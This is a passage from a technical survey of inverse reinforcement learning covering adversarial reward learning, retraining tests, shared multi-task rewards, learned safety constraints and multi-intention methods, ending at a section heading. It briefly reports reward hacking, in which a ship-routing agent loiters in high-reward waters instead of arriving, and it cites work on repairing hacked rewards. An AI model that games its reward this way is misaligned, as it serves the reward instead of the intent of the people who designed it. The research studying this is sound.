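If nothing restricts f, it always ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For the heater, this is the button reward. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" because it scores each action by what the best policy would do under the original dynamics.

### The conditions for recovering a reward

To separate the reward from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues split f into two functions:

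f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs the potential shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if all of the following hold:

- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- All the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
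- Training reaches the optimal f.

The heater's rooms are linked because the agent can reach each of them from the cold room by pressing one button, but states that only alternate between morning and evening are not linked. Even the leftover constant can do harm in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, because adding a positive amount to the reward at every step rewards the agent for not reaching it.

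Fu and colleagues first tested the method in random environments with 16 states and four actions. When g depended only on the state, they recovered the true reward, and a policy computed from it was optimal after they changed the dynamics. A reward that could also depend on the action produced a policy barely better than random after the same change. In a harder test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot and trained a new policy on the state-only reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for an imitation policy carried over unchanged.

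However, restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the policy trained with the state-only version scored 892 at plain imitation, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840. The proof also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the problems in the original environment stem from this assumption.

### What the discriminator stops checking

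In step 2, logistic regression raises f(s, a) in proportion to 1 − D times how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and lowers it in proportion to D times how often the current policy does. Once neither takes that action, the data no longer constrain f(s, a).

Suppose the junction also has a farm track that the person never uses. An untrained policy takes it a third of the time, so f for the track falls and the policy soon abandons it. The track then appears in neither set of data. In a neural network, the same parameters determine f for every road, so later adjustments for the motorway can also change f for the track. If f were a table with a separate entry for each road, the track's entry would stay low. If f for the track drifts up to 0, the track becomes the road with the highest reward. The trained policy may keep avoiding it, because it learns only from the roads it tries.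 A new agent starts by trying all three, and the soft-optimal choice under this reward, counting only the junction itself, is to take the track half the time.

In an appendix to the paper that introduced the method, Fu and colleagues wrote that rewards commonly explain behaviour only near the current policy, because the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. This makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. As a partial remedy, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

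Many early IRL algorithms were less prone to this failure. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that these algorithms trained a policy to convergence for every candidate reward, so in effect they retrained at each step. Alternating small updates to the reward and the policy takes far less compute, but it doesn't guarantee that a new agent can learn from the final reward.

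### A car between two flags

In 2018, Gleave and Habryka tested adversarial IRL on a simulated car in a valley between two mountains, with a flag on each peak. Touching either flag ended the episode, with a reward of +100 for the goal flag and −100 for the decoy. The car also received a penalty that grew with the square of the force it used.

When the goal was always on the same side, a handful of demonstrations was enough to learn a near-optimal policy. In the other version, the goal was always the flag of one colour, but its side changed at random between episodes. Adversarial IRL did not reliably find a good policy in this version even after 100 demonstrations, although the learner could see where both flags were.

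Gleave and Habryka report that training a new policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside that reward performed well. Their graphs show the best of five runs, so a reward that worked for one new agent in five could still look successful.

### A robot arm with a preferred speed

Glazer and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the retraining test in 2024. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target behind a wall, and the reward for doing so was known. The demonstrator also had a simple style preference, which was to move the tip of the arm at a set speed in one experiment and to keep the total size of its motor commands near a set value in the other. The learner had to infer the style reward from 60,000 demonstrations, using a version of adversarial IRL that adds the known task reward to f inside the discriminator.

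The policy trained alongside the reward picked up the style. A new agent, trained with the same arm and target on the known task reward plus the learned style reward, always completed the task but did not adopt the style. The same happened on two other tasks, closing a drawer and pressing a button. In the speed experiment, the correlation between the learned and true style rewards was only 0.18, whereas a reward learned from several tasks reached 0.88 on a task it had not been trained on.

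The theorem of Fu and colleagues assumes a reward that depends only on the current state, so it covers neither this experiment nor the mountain car. The reward in this experiment depends on speed, which involves two successive states, and on the size of the motor command, which depends on the action. The mountain car's penalty for using force also depends on the action.

### Which cause explains which failure?

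Ambiguity explains why a reward fails after the dynamics change, as in the random environments of Fu and colleagues. It cannot explain why the new robot arm failed at the same task with the same target, because potential shaping would not have changed the best behaviour there. But it does make the correlation of 0.18 weaker evidence that the reward was wrong. Even if training had gone perfectly, f would have equalled the style reward plus shaping terms. This sum might also correlate poorly with the style reward, even though a new agent trained on it could still learn the right style. The new agent's failure is better evidence that something was wrong with the reward.

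The robot-arm result is most consistent with the reward overfitting to the policy it was trained with. That policy learned the style, so the reward must have been informative about the behaviour the policy was trying at the time, but a new agent behaves differently at first. Gleave and Habryka give the same explanation for their retraining failures. Neither experiment measured f on actions the policy had abandoned, so neither tested this explanation directly.

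Gleave and Habryka also conjecture, based on the contrast between the fixed and variable goals, that the policy collapses onto one mode of behaviour. Generative adversarial networks are known to do this, for instance when they produce convincing pictures of only one kind of object. In the mountain car, the policy might learn to drive left well and never learn to drive right. But the variable version also needs a more complicated reward, since the left-hand peak is good in some episodes and bad in others, and a network could fail to learn that without any collapse. Collapse also doesn't explain the robot arm result, because the jointly trained policy imitated the demonstrator successfully.

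Sometimes the reward is adequate but the new agent fails to learn from it. A natural way to check for this is to train an agent on the true reward. Glazer and colleagues trained their demonstrators this way, with the same learning algorithm, and the demonstrators learned both the task and the style. However, while learning the reward, the researchers scaled down its influence until the policy made progress on the task, whereas the new agents received it at full strength from the start. This difference probably matters little, because new agents did learn the style from full-strength rewards that had been learned from several tasks.

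### Retraining tests in 2025 and 2026

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) is the largest recent test on real behaviour. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker ships in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about seven kilometres wide, and let an agent move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was. They then froze each learned reward and trained new agents on it from three random starts. The table gives the share of episodes in which a new agent reached its destination on voyages kept out of training, with the standard deviation across the three runs where they report it.

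| Reward given to the new agent | Destinations reached |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 9% |
| Weighted sum of features, from maximum causal entropy IRL | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, one unrestricted function | 59% ± 1 |
| Adversarial, with a code for each ship | 59% ± 5 |
| Adversarial, state-only g with a separate shaping term | 81% ± 6 |
| Yu and colleagues' original code for context-based IRL | 35% ± 24 |
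| Discriminator from an imitation method | 62% ± 11 |

The form that Fu and colleagues recommend did best, and adversarial rewards in general trained new agents far better than the 2018 and 2024 experiments might suggest. Whether some rewards work still depends on the random start, as shown by the spread of 24 points for the original context-based code.

The worst result came from optimising an imperfect reward too much, not from adversarial training. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues fitted the weighted sum of features by full planning, with no discriminator. When a new agent was trained on this reward, its success rate rose to 38.5 per cent and then fell to 17.5 per cent as training continued, because the agent learned to loiter in high-reward waters instead of arriving.

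The jointly trained policies were also a poor guide to how good the rewards were. In the version with a code for each ship, the policy trained alongside the reward reached only 4 per cent of destinations, while new agents trained on the same reward reached 59 per cent. The reverse happened with the robot arm. In theory, the discriminator from the imitation method should end up at one half everywhere and so give a new agent nothing to learn from. That it worked at all suggests that its training stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

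Reaching the destination is a modest standard, and the agents trained on adversarial rewards took indirect routes. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used planning to generate whole routes from the unrestricted adversarial rewards, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. The weighted sum produced the most realistic routes, which followed the right corridor but did not stop at the destination. Whether a reward passes a test therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues claim their retraining results only for the environment and learning algorithm they used.

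Language models have given better results. *IR³* (2026) reconstructed the reward behind a trained language model and used it to train a new copy, which achieved 96 to 99 per cent of the original's improvement in true reward. In one comparison, a judge preferred the new copy's answers 48.5 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean the two were indistinguishable. This is an easier test than the ones with robots and ships, because the new copy's training started from the same model as the original's. That model could already write fluent answers, so the new copy was unlikely to spend its early training on the random behaviour that exposes errors in a reward.

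Rewards learned from people's feedback show similar weaknesses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which such rewards failed to train new policies from a different random start. The paper's own repaired rewards mostly still worked when new policies had a different start or trained for longer. In a glucose monitoring simulation, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper advises training new policies for the same number of steps as the earlier ones, which avoids the problem but leaves the flaw in the reward.

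### Steadier training and training without an adversary

Researchers have also tried to make the adversarial training itself more stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to the reasoning of language models, with three changes. The discriminator trains on stored samples from earlier rounds, it takes several steps for each step of the policy, and its rewards are clipped to a fixed range. Storing old samples extends the remedy that Fu and colleagues used in 2017. It keeps abandoned behaviour in the training data, which limits how far f can drift on that behaviour.

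Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, replace adversarial training with maximising the probability of the demonstrations, and limit how much the reward can change in one update. They prove that no update makes the demonstrations less probable if the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward at each update. The practical version, PIRO, only approximates this procedure. With one demonstration of a simulated four-legged robot, PIRO scored 5,967, close to the demonstrator's 5,926, while adversarial IRL scored 991. On a two-legged walker, PIRO scored 5,644 and adversarial IRL scored 73.

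These scores appear to come from the policies trained alongside the rewards, so they show steadier imitation but not whether a new agent trained on those rewards would succeed. There is less evidence on transfer. On a simulated moon landing with added wind, policies using PIRO's reward generally landed well but sometimes failed.

Other methods do not train a policy jointly with the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) divide the problem into two ordinary statistical tasks. A classifier first estimates the demonstrator's action probabilities. Regression then finds the one reward that fits those probabilities and a normalisation chosen in advance, such as a known reward for doing nothing. Any imitation method can supply the probabilities. In one set of simulations, the researchers took them from adversarial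 IRL and discarded the reward it had learned.

This method, called GenPQR, has no changing policy to make f drift. In simulations with 40 possible actions, its mean squared reward error stayed below 0.5, while that of an earlier two-stage method rose above 4. The earlier method learns only from occasions when the demonstrator took the reference action, and these become rarer as the number of actions grows. However, these simulations compared the learned rewards with the true ones and did not train new agents on them.

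Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that, as long as the dynamics stay the same, the logarithm of the action probabilities is enough to rank policies correctly. In principle, an ordinary classifier therefore supplies a reward that would pass a retraining test in the original environment. But the classifier has little data on actions the demonstrator rarely takes, and a small error in a probability near zero becomes a large error in its logarithm. The guarantee for GenPQR covers the average error over situations the demonstrator visits, but a new agent starts in different ones.

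Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use a similar approach for robots with continuous actions. They train a diffusion policy, which imitates the demonstrator by turning random noise into an action in small steps. The direction of each step shows which nearby actions the demonstrator would be more likely to take, and under the soft-optimal model Q also increases in that direction. From these directions they reconstruct Q, then the value of each state, and finally the reward, training each part once. They report rewards as good as or better than those of leading methods, usually in a half to a third of the training time. To anchor Q, they require demonstrated actions to score higher than slightly altered ones. They compare only nearby actions because several very different actions may be equally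 good, so the requirement constrains Q little for actions far from any demonstration.

A more direct remedy is to make retraining part of the objective. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes BC-IRL, a 2023 method that adjusts the reward so that the policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely, instead of just raising the reward around the demonstrations.

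These methods have made training more stable, and GenPQR and the diffusion method remove the changing policy that the reward could overfit. The methods have done less to address behaviour missing from the data. In Tran and colleagues' altered recommender, GenPQR was one of the two single-task methods that did worse as agents spent more time in states the user had never visited.

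## Can the preferences a person brings to every task be learned?

Glazer and colleagues learned a reward for a robot arm's preferred speed from a single task, but a new agent trained on that reward did not adopt the speed. They proposed learning the reward from several tasks at once. Like Amin and colleagues, they split the reward into a task reward that the observer knows and an unknown shared reward that the demonstrator brings to every task. A designer can use a camera to check whether a household robot has taken out the rubbish, but it is much harder to write down how the robot should behave along the way, such as handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Glazer and colleagues call the reward for this behaviour the common-sense reward. Their learner has only demonstrations labelled by task, and it doesn't choose its tasks or receive corrections.

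### Subtracting the goal

A choice between two parking spaces shows why it helps to know the task reward. The near space boxes in a neighbour, and the far one doesn't. The task reward for parking near is 1 on a quick stop and 2 on a trip with heavy shopping. A soft-optimal driver takes the far space on 73 per cent of quick stops and 50 per cent of shopping trips, which are log-odds of 1 and 0. The observer adds the forgone task reward to these log-odds and gets 1 + 1 = 2 for the quick stop and 0 + 2 = 2 for the shopping trip. Courtesy is therefore worth 2 to this driver on both trips, and the observer can use that number to predict the driver's choices on a new kind of trip.

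Glazer and colleagues build the same subtraction into adversarial IRL, in which a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from a policy's. Each task t has its own policy πₜ and its own known reward rₜ, but all the tasks use the same function f:

Dₜ(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′) + rₜ(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′) + rₜ(s, a, s′)) + πₜ(a|s))

The algorithm goes through the tasks in turn, carrying f over from one to the next. For each task, it adjusts f and then improves that task's policy on rₜ + f. After training, the researchers discard the policies and keep f. To train an agent on a new task, they add f to that task's known reward. They need no demonstrations of the new task, whereas the meta-learning methods need at least one.

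With a single task, f can fit anything that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour in that task. Suppose a driver takes the far parking space out of courtesy, but it is also the only one in the shade. The driver's choices then show only the combined value of shade and courtesy. In a second car park, where the far space is in the sun, a reward for shade would predict the wrong choices, so f has to give more weight to courtesy. However, if the considerate space were shaded in every car park the driver used, observing more of them would not separate the two preferences.

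In tasks with many steps, f also absorbs the shaping terms γVₜ(s′) − Vₜ(s), where Vₜ measures how well placed the demonstrator is to reach that task's goal. These terms should cancel, but f is a neural network, and in a new task it has to score situations outside its training data, where its leftover scores for progress towards the old goal may not cancel. Training on several goals makes f less likely to contain any one goal's shaping terms, but then no single f can fit every task exactly. An exact fit would require a separate shaping function for each task, like the h of Fu and colleagues, which this discriminator lacks.

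Variety may also help by keeping more kinds of behaviour in the training data. When many policies are learning different tasks, f is less likely to drift on actions that any one of them has stopped taking. Glazer and colleagues did not test how much each of these effects contributes.

### Five targets, then six tasks

The experiments used Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for one type of robot arm. One shared reward penalised the arm in proportion to how far the speed of its tip was from 0.8, and the other in proportion to how far the total size of its motor commands was from 3.

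Glazer and colleagues first varied only the target within a task, such as the position of the drawer that the arm had to close. For each of five tasks, they learned a reward from demonstrations on five targets and trained new agents on it. On new targets in the same task, the agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the intended speed and 90 to 92 per cent of the intended command size. Each reward came from 50,000 demonstrations, whereas the single-target reward had failed with 60,000, so the improvement did not come from more data.

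The same rewards did not transfer to the other four tasks, where agents reached only 20 to 50 per cent of the intended speed and 43 to 63 per cent of the intended command size. The averages over these 20 transfers were 33 and 56 per cent, compared with about 40 and 52 per cent for agents with no shared reward in a later experiment. The comparison is rough because the later experiment used a different test task, but it suggests that a reward learned from one task was of almost no use in another. This is surprising for command size, since that preference depends only on the action and is the same in every state.

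In the final experiment, the researchers learned f from six tasks with five targets each, then trained an agent on a new task. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Reward given to the agent | Command size (target 3) | Tasks completed | Speed (target 0.8) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true shared reward (demonstrator) | 2.95 | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned shared reward | 2.75 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 98.9% |
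| Task reward only | 1.57 | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Whole reward, learned for each task | 1.30 | 63.5% | 0.11 | 67.5% |

The learned command-size reward closed 86 per cent of the gap between having no shared reward and having the true one, and the learned speed reward closed 76 per cent. On the unseen task, the learned command-size reward had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, slightly below the 0.88 for speed.

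The last row comes from a version of adversarial IRL that had to learn each task's whole reward without knowing the goal. It did worse than the shared-reward method even though it also had demonstrations of the test task. This shows how much the learner gains from knowing the task reward, but doesn't measure how much it gains from variety in the training tasks. A better test of variety would compare agents trained on the same unseen task with rewards learned from one, two or more of the six tasks.

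### How far would this carry over to people?

The method largely passed the retraining test on an unseen task, but the conditions were very favourable. The demonstrators were programs trained with the same learning algorithm as the new agents, so they erred in much the same way as the method assumes, which a person may not do. Every task also used the same arm, actions and observation format. To learn the speed preference, the network only had to find the numbers giving the position of the arm's tip, which had the same meaning in every task.

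Both preferences were also one-line formulas that did not depend on the task. A preference for closing cupboard doors is different, since it applies only where there are cupboards and only when nobody is about to use them. To learn it from demonstrations, f would have to identify cupboards in kitchens that were not in the demonstrations. A few tasks might be enough to separate a preferred speed from six sets of targets, but learning a long list of such conditional habits could require many more, and the experiments do not show how the number of tasks grows with the length of the list.

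Glazer and colleagues gave the learner each task reward exactly, which is the most demanding of their conditions. They argue that task rewards are relatively simple to design, and this is plausible for taking out the rubbish. But f has to account for everything the demonstrator wants that the stated task reward leaves out.

### When the task reward is incomplete

Suppose the observer of the parking driver forgets that the shopping is heavy, and counts the near space as worth 1 on both kinds of trip. The observer still infers from the quick stops that courtesy is worth 2, but now infers from the shopping trips that it is worth 0 + 1 = 1. With equal numbers of each kind of trip, the single value that makes the two records most probable is 1.47. A machine using this value would box in the neighbour 63 per cent of the time on a later trip where the near space is worth 2 and the observer knows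 it, compared with 50 per cent for the driver.

Here the observer can at least detect the mistake, because the two kinds of trip imply different values for courtesy. If the observer had left out 1 unit of convenience from both, each kind of trip would have implied that courtesy was worth 1. More trips with the same omission would have made the observer more confident in the wrong value. Getting the scale of the task reward wrong causes a similar problem. If a demonstrator cares twice as much about the goal as the stated reward implies, f has to supply the other half, so it contains part of the goal.

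*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the observer knows the task reward. The designer lists only the features that a task reward could depend on. The algorithm infers the demonstrator's overall reward by IRL, then uses those features to construct a task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as possible. It treats the remainder as the shared part. In one test, a robot learned from 32 demonstrations to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The listed features were the positions of the tray and the goal, so the limit on tilting had to be captured by the remainder. Across the simulated tests, which also included wiping and following a wall, the method's success rate in new situations was up to 72 per cent higher than that of the next best method.

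The decomposition depends on which features are on the list. If distance from the shops is included, the algorithm can attribute the driver's choice of the far space entirely to a liking for distance, and none of it to courtesy. The remainder represents what the designer intends only if the features that serve the goal are different from those that express a shared preference.

An observer who doesn't separate out people's goals can mistake the most common goal for a shared preference. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied this using people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations. Their users have different goals but all dislike unsafe behaviour. If that dislike is strong enough, a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But they prove that once one group supplies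 a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking completely, so it reflects the group's goals too. In one simulation, the majority preferred a speed of 0 to a speed of 5 and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour but also overrated staying still.

Their remedy is to transfer skills instead of a reward. They use the comparisons to learn a set of skills, each of which should already be safe, and then train an agent to combine them on the new task using only that task's reward. This substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in their simulations, but the agent can do only what some combination of the learned skills allows.

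### Limits in place of rewards

Some shared preferences are better described as constraints, which forbid certain states or actions or limit how often they may occur. Glazer and colleagues compare a hard constraint to a reward of minus infinity for whatever is forbidden and zero for everything else. A hard constraint cannot express a mild wish to save electricity, because someone with that wish will still switch on a light when they need one.

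A finite reward cannot express a rule that no goal overrides. If courtesy is worth 2 to the driver and the near space is worth 5, the soft-optimal driver takes the near space 95 per cent of the time, whereas a driver who treats boxing in a neighbour as forbidden never takes it. A constraint on states alone cannot express rules about the order of events, such as washing your hands before touching food, so *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints over time.

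Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a shared reward can also fail to express a limit on how often something happens, even if the observer knows every task reward. In their example, the demonstrator has two actions and may take each at most half the time, so only an even split is allowed. In one task, the two actions earn the same, so a shared penalty has to treat them equally to produce the even split. In the other, the second action earns 1 more, so its penalty has to be 1 higher, and no single penalty works in both tasks. The penalty needed to enforce a limit depends on how much the task rewards breaking it, but the method of Glazer and colleagues applies the same penalty in every task.

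### Learning the walls of a maze

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presented an early method that used several tasks with known goals to find a constraint they shared. The method searched for trajectories that would have served the demonstrator's goal better than the one chosen, and inferred that each must have broken the constraint.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning with neural networks in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For each task, they train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraint. They then change the constraint to penalise what these policies do but the demonstrators do not, and repeat both steps. The penalty for breaking the constraint can differ between tasks, so Lindner and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply.

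With one task, this method tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do, including things that were merely out of the way. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and taking their average or maximum did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. Like the robot-arm experiments, this suggests that the tasks have to constrain one shared function during training.

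Identifying a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible when there are as many sufficiently different demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, and each would have earned more by breaking the rule. A maze with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 demonstrators. If breaking a rule would not earn a demonstrator more in any task, the demonstrations contain no evidence of the rule. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from the same source as the old ones. Their bound on the number of tasks needed quadruples when the permitted error halves.

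### Staying within what people have done

Lindner and colleagues' method works without task rewards, so these can be unknown or incomplete. The method records each demonstrator's feature counts, such as the expected time spent over the speed limit, and allows any policy whose counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators' counts. If every demonstrator keeps a count within a limit, any weighted average of their counts is within it too. Any allowed policy is therefore safe in the demonstrators' environment if the demonstrations were safe and the features cover everything the limits depend on.

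In simulated grids that limited how often an agent could visit certain squares, the constraint method always produced safe policies, while three methods based on IRL did not. One of the three knew the task rewards and learned a shared penalty, as Glazer and colleagues do, but used maximum entropy IRL instead of a discriminator. The grids favoured the constraint method because the true preferences were limits of the kind that a shared penalty may be unable to express.

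In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then asked for a car that went straight on. The car drove safely and, with about 200 demonstrations, performed well. When the search found no permitted policy, the car waited at the junction. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues show that the restriction cannot be loosened without further assumptions, because any policy outside it might break a limit that all the demonstrations obey.

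### Does a learned constraint transfer?

Since 2024, researchers have compared the two approaches directly. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) found that learning a correction to a known reward worked at least as well as learning an explicit constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the correction is easier to learn. Its bound on the data needed is smaller by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But the paper also proves that a new task's reward, or a change in the dynamics, can cancel the correction and make the forbidden behaviour worthwhile again. A learned constraint still rules out that behaviour wherever the dangerous situations in the new environment overlap with those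 in the original.

A learned constraint can still depend on the dynamics. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. A careful driver never hits the tree or gets so close at speed that a crash is unavoidable. The demonstrations therefore fit both a rule against hitting the tree and a rule against entering any state where a crash is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint learning recovers the second rule, which forbids a larger set of states for a car that steers and brakes poorly. In simulations with about 200 tasks, the learned constraints approximated this set for both an agile and a sluggish car.

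A constraint learned from the sluggish car makes an agile car needlessly cautious. A constraint learned from the agile car works in principle for the sluggish one, because it contains little more than the tree itself, and a planner for the sluggish car can work out how early to brake. Observing the same car on more tasks fills gaps in the data but leads to the same set of forbidden states. Qadri and colleagues suggest finding the tree by observing cars with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

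Gaps in the data remain a problem in newer methods that learn shared constraints and individual preferences together. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used ten routes from a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, on a grid where neither could enter water. The routes were not labelled by traveller, so their method had to infer who took each one as well as the constraints. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveller had any reason to visit.

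## What if nobody records which task the person is doing?

Most records of behaviour have no task labels. A phone can log where its owner walks but not why, and methods that pool labelled tasks require labels showing which trips had the same purpose. Without those labels, multi-intention IRL has to infer the goals as well as the rewards.

### One reward for two goals

Suppose a person walks every morning to either the café or the library, which are equally far from home. The café is worth 4 more to them than the library on café days and 4 less on library days. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the person goes to each place half the time. The single reward that best fits this behaviour gives both places the same value, as with the merged record of drives to work and visits to a friend.

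That reward gives the right proportions until something changes. Suppose the person moves to a flat nearer the café, so that going there saves them effort worth 2. Someone who valued both places equally would choose the café on 88 per cent of mornings. The real person, who still prefers the library on half of mornings, would choose it on only 56 per cent.

### Sorting the trips

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, alternate between sorting trajectories and fitting rewards, a procedure that statisticians call expectation-maximisation:

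1. Choose a number of goals, K, and give each one a random reward.
2. For each trajectory, work out the probability that each goal produced it, allowing for how common the goal is.
3. Refit each goal's reward to all the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities, and update how common each goal is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose that, under the current rewards, a person heading for the café turns towards it at any corner with probability 0.8, and a person heading for the library turns towards the café with probability 0.2. On one trip, the person turns towards the café twice and towards the library once. The probability of this trip is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the goal is the café, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is the library. If the goals are equally common, the trip counts 80 per cent towards the café's reward and 20 per cent towards the library's. As the rewards become more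 distinct, most trips count almost entirely towards one goal's reward.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on 12 paths that two simulated walkers took across a small grid with puddles. One walker avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The researchers allowed the algorithm five goals, and it returned two distinct policies and three copies. It gave one of the second walker's paths a 30 per cent chance of belonging to the first walker, which was reasonable because either walker could have taken that path.

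In a driving simulator, a person drove in four styles, including one that collided with every car. Sorting the recordings into groups before learning from them led to much better imitation of a new driver than pooling all four styles.

Sorting trajectories accurately depends on inferring the rewards accurately. In another example from the same paper, the one observed trajectory is a shortest path to the goal that happens to miss the puddles. Many other paths are equally short, but the reward that makes this one most probable includes a dislike of puddles. With few trajectories per goal, the method can infer a preference from a coincidence like this, and that preference can then determine which trajectories it assigns to the group.

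The alternation can also settle on a poor grouping that no small change improves. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, reduce this risk by starting from clusters of trajectories with similar features. They prove that this starting point already gives nearly optimal rewards if the behaviours are distinct enough.

### Letting the data set the number of goals

An observer rarely knows the number of goals, K, in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer it using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to a new goal. The weight for assigning a trajectory to an existing goal is the number of trajectories already assigned to that goal, multiplied by the probability of the new trajectory under it. The weight for assigning it to a new goal is a parameter α, multiplied by the trajectory's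 average probability under rewards drawn from the prior over rewards.

Suppose the observer has recorded nine café trips and sets α to 1. The person next walks to the park, a trip with probability 0.001 under the café reward and 0.1 on average under the prior. The weights are 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 for the café goal and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for a new goal, so the observer assigns the trip to a new goal with probability 0.92. If the person instead walks to the café with one detour, the café reward might give that trip a probability of 0.02. The weights are then 0.18 and 0.1, so the observer still assigns the trip to a new goal with probability 0.36.

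The observer's choice of α and of the prior over rewards still affects the answer. With α = 1, before seeing any behaviour, the observer expects about three goals in 12 trips and seven or eight in 1,000.

With three simulated drivers, Choi and Kim's method found between 3.1 and 3.3 groups on average. It was less accurate on four styles of playing a Mario game, each recorded three times. It found five groups, put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, and split the enemy killer's games between two groups. The rewards it inferred for those two groups were both 1.00 for killing enemies, but −1.00 and −0.42 for coins. It is hard to tell from only three games whether the player wanted something different in one of them or just ran into more coins. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did worse, mixing several styles together even after 100 restarts.

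*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lets the number of goals grow with the data, but represents the rewards with neural networks. The goals share one network that turns the situation into reward features, and each goal has its own smaller network, so evidence about one goal can help in learning the others.

### When the goal changes on the way

All these methods assume one goal per trajectory, but a person may set out for the library and decide halfway to get a coffee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) was among the early papers to drop this assumption. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed probability of switching from each goal to each other goal at every step. Time already spent on a goal doesn't affect this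 probability, so someone who has just sat down in the café is as likely to leave as someone who has been there for three hours.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching depend on location and the reward depend on the last few states. The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. A maze with 127 positions has 127² = 16,129 possible histories of two positions.

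Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace these rules with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Their method, PRISM, uses the network to give each goal k a weight fₖ at every step. It combines this weight with the probability that goal k's policy πₖ gives to the observed action:

P(goal k) = fₖ · πₖ(a|s) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(a|s)

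For example, suppose the network gives the café a weight of 0.6 and the library 0.4, and the person turns towards the library. If that turn has probability 0.1 under the café goal and 0.9 under the library goal, the probability of the library goal rises to 0.36/0.42, or 86 per cent.

PRISM then trains the network to match these probabilities and refits the rewards, weighting every step by the probability of each goal. Sheng and colleagues prove that the fitting problem splits exactly into one problem for the network and a separate one for each reward. A known formula solves each reward problem directly, so fitting the mouse data below took about five minutes on a laptop. Optional penalties help keep the network's weights from changing too quickly.

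### PRISM in a grid with barriers

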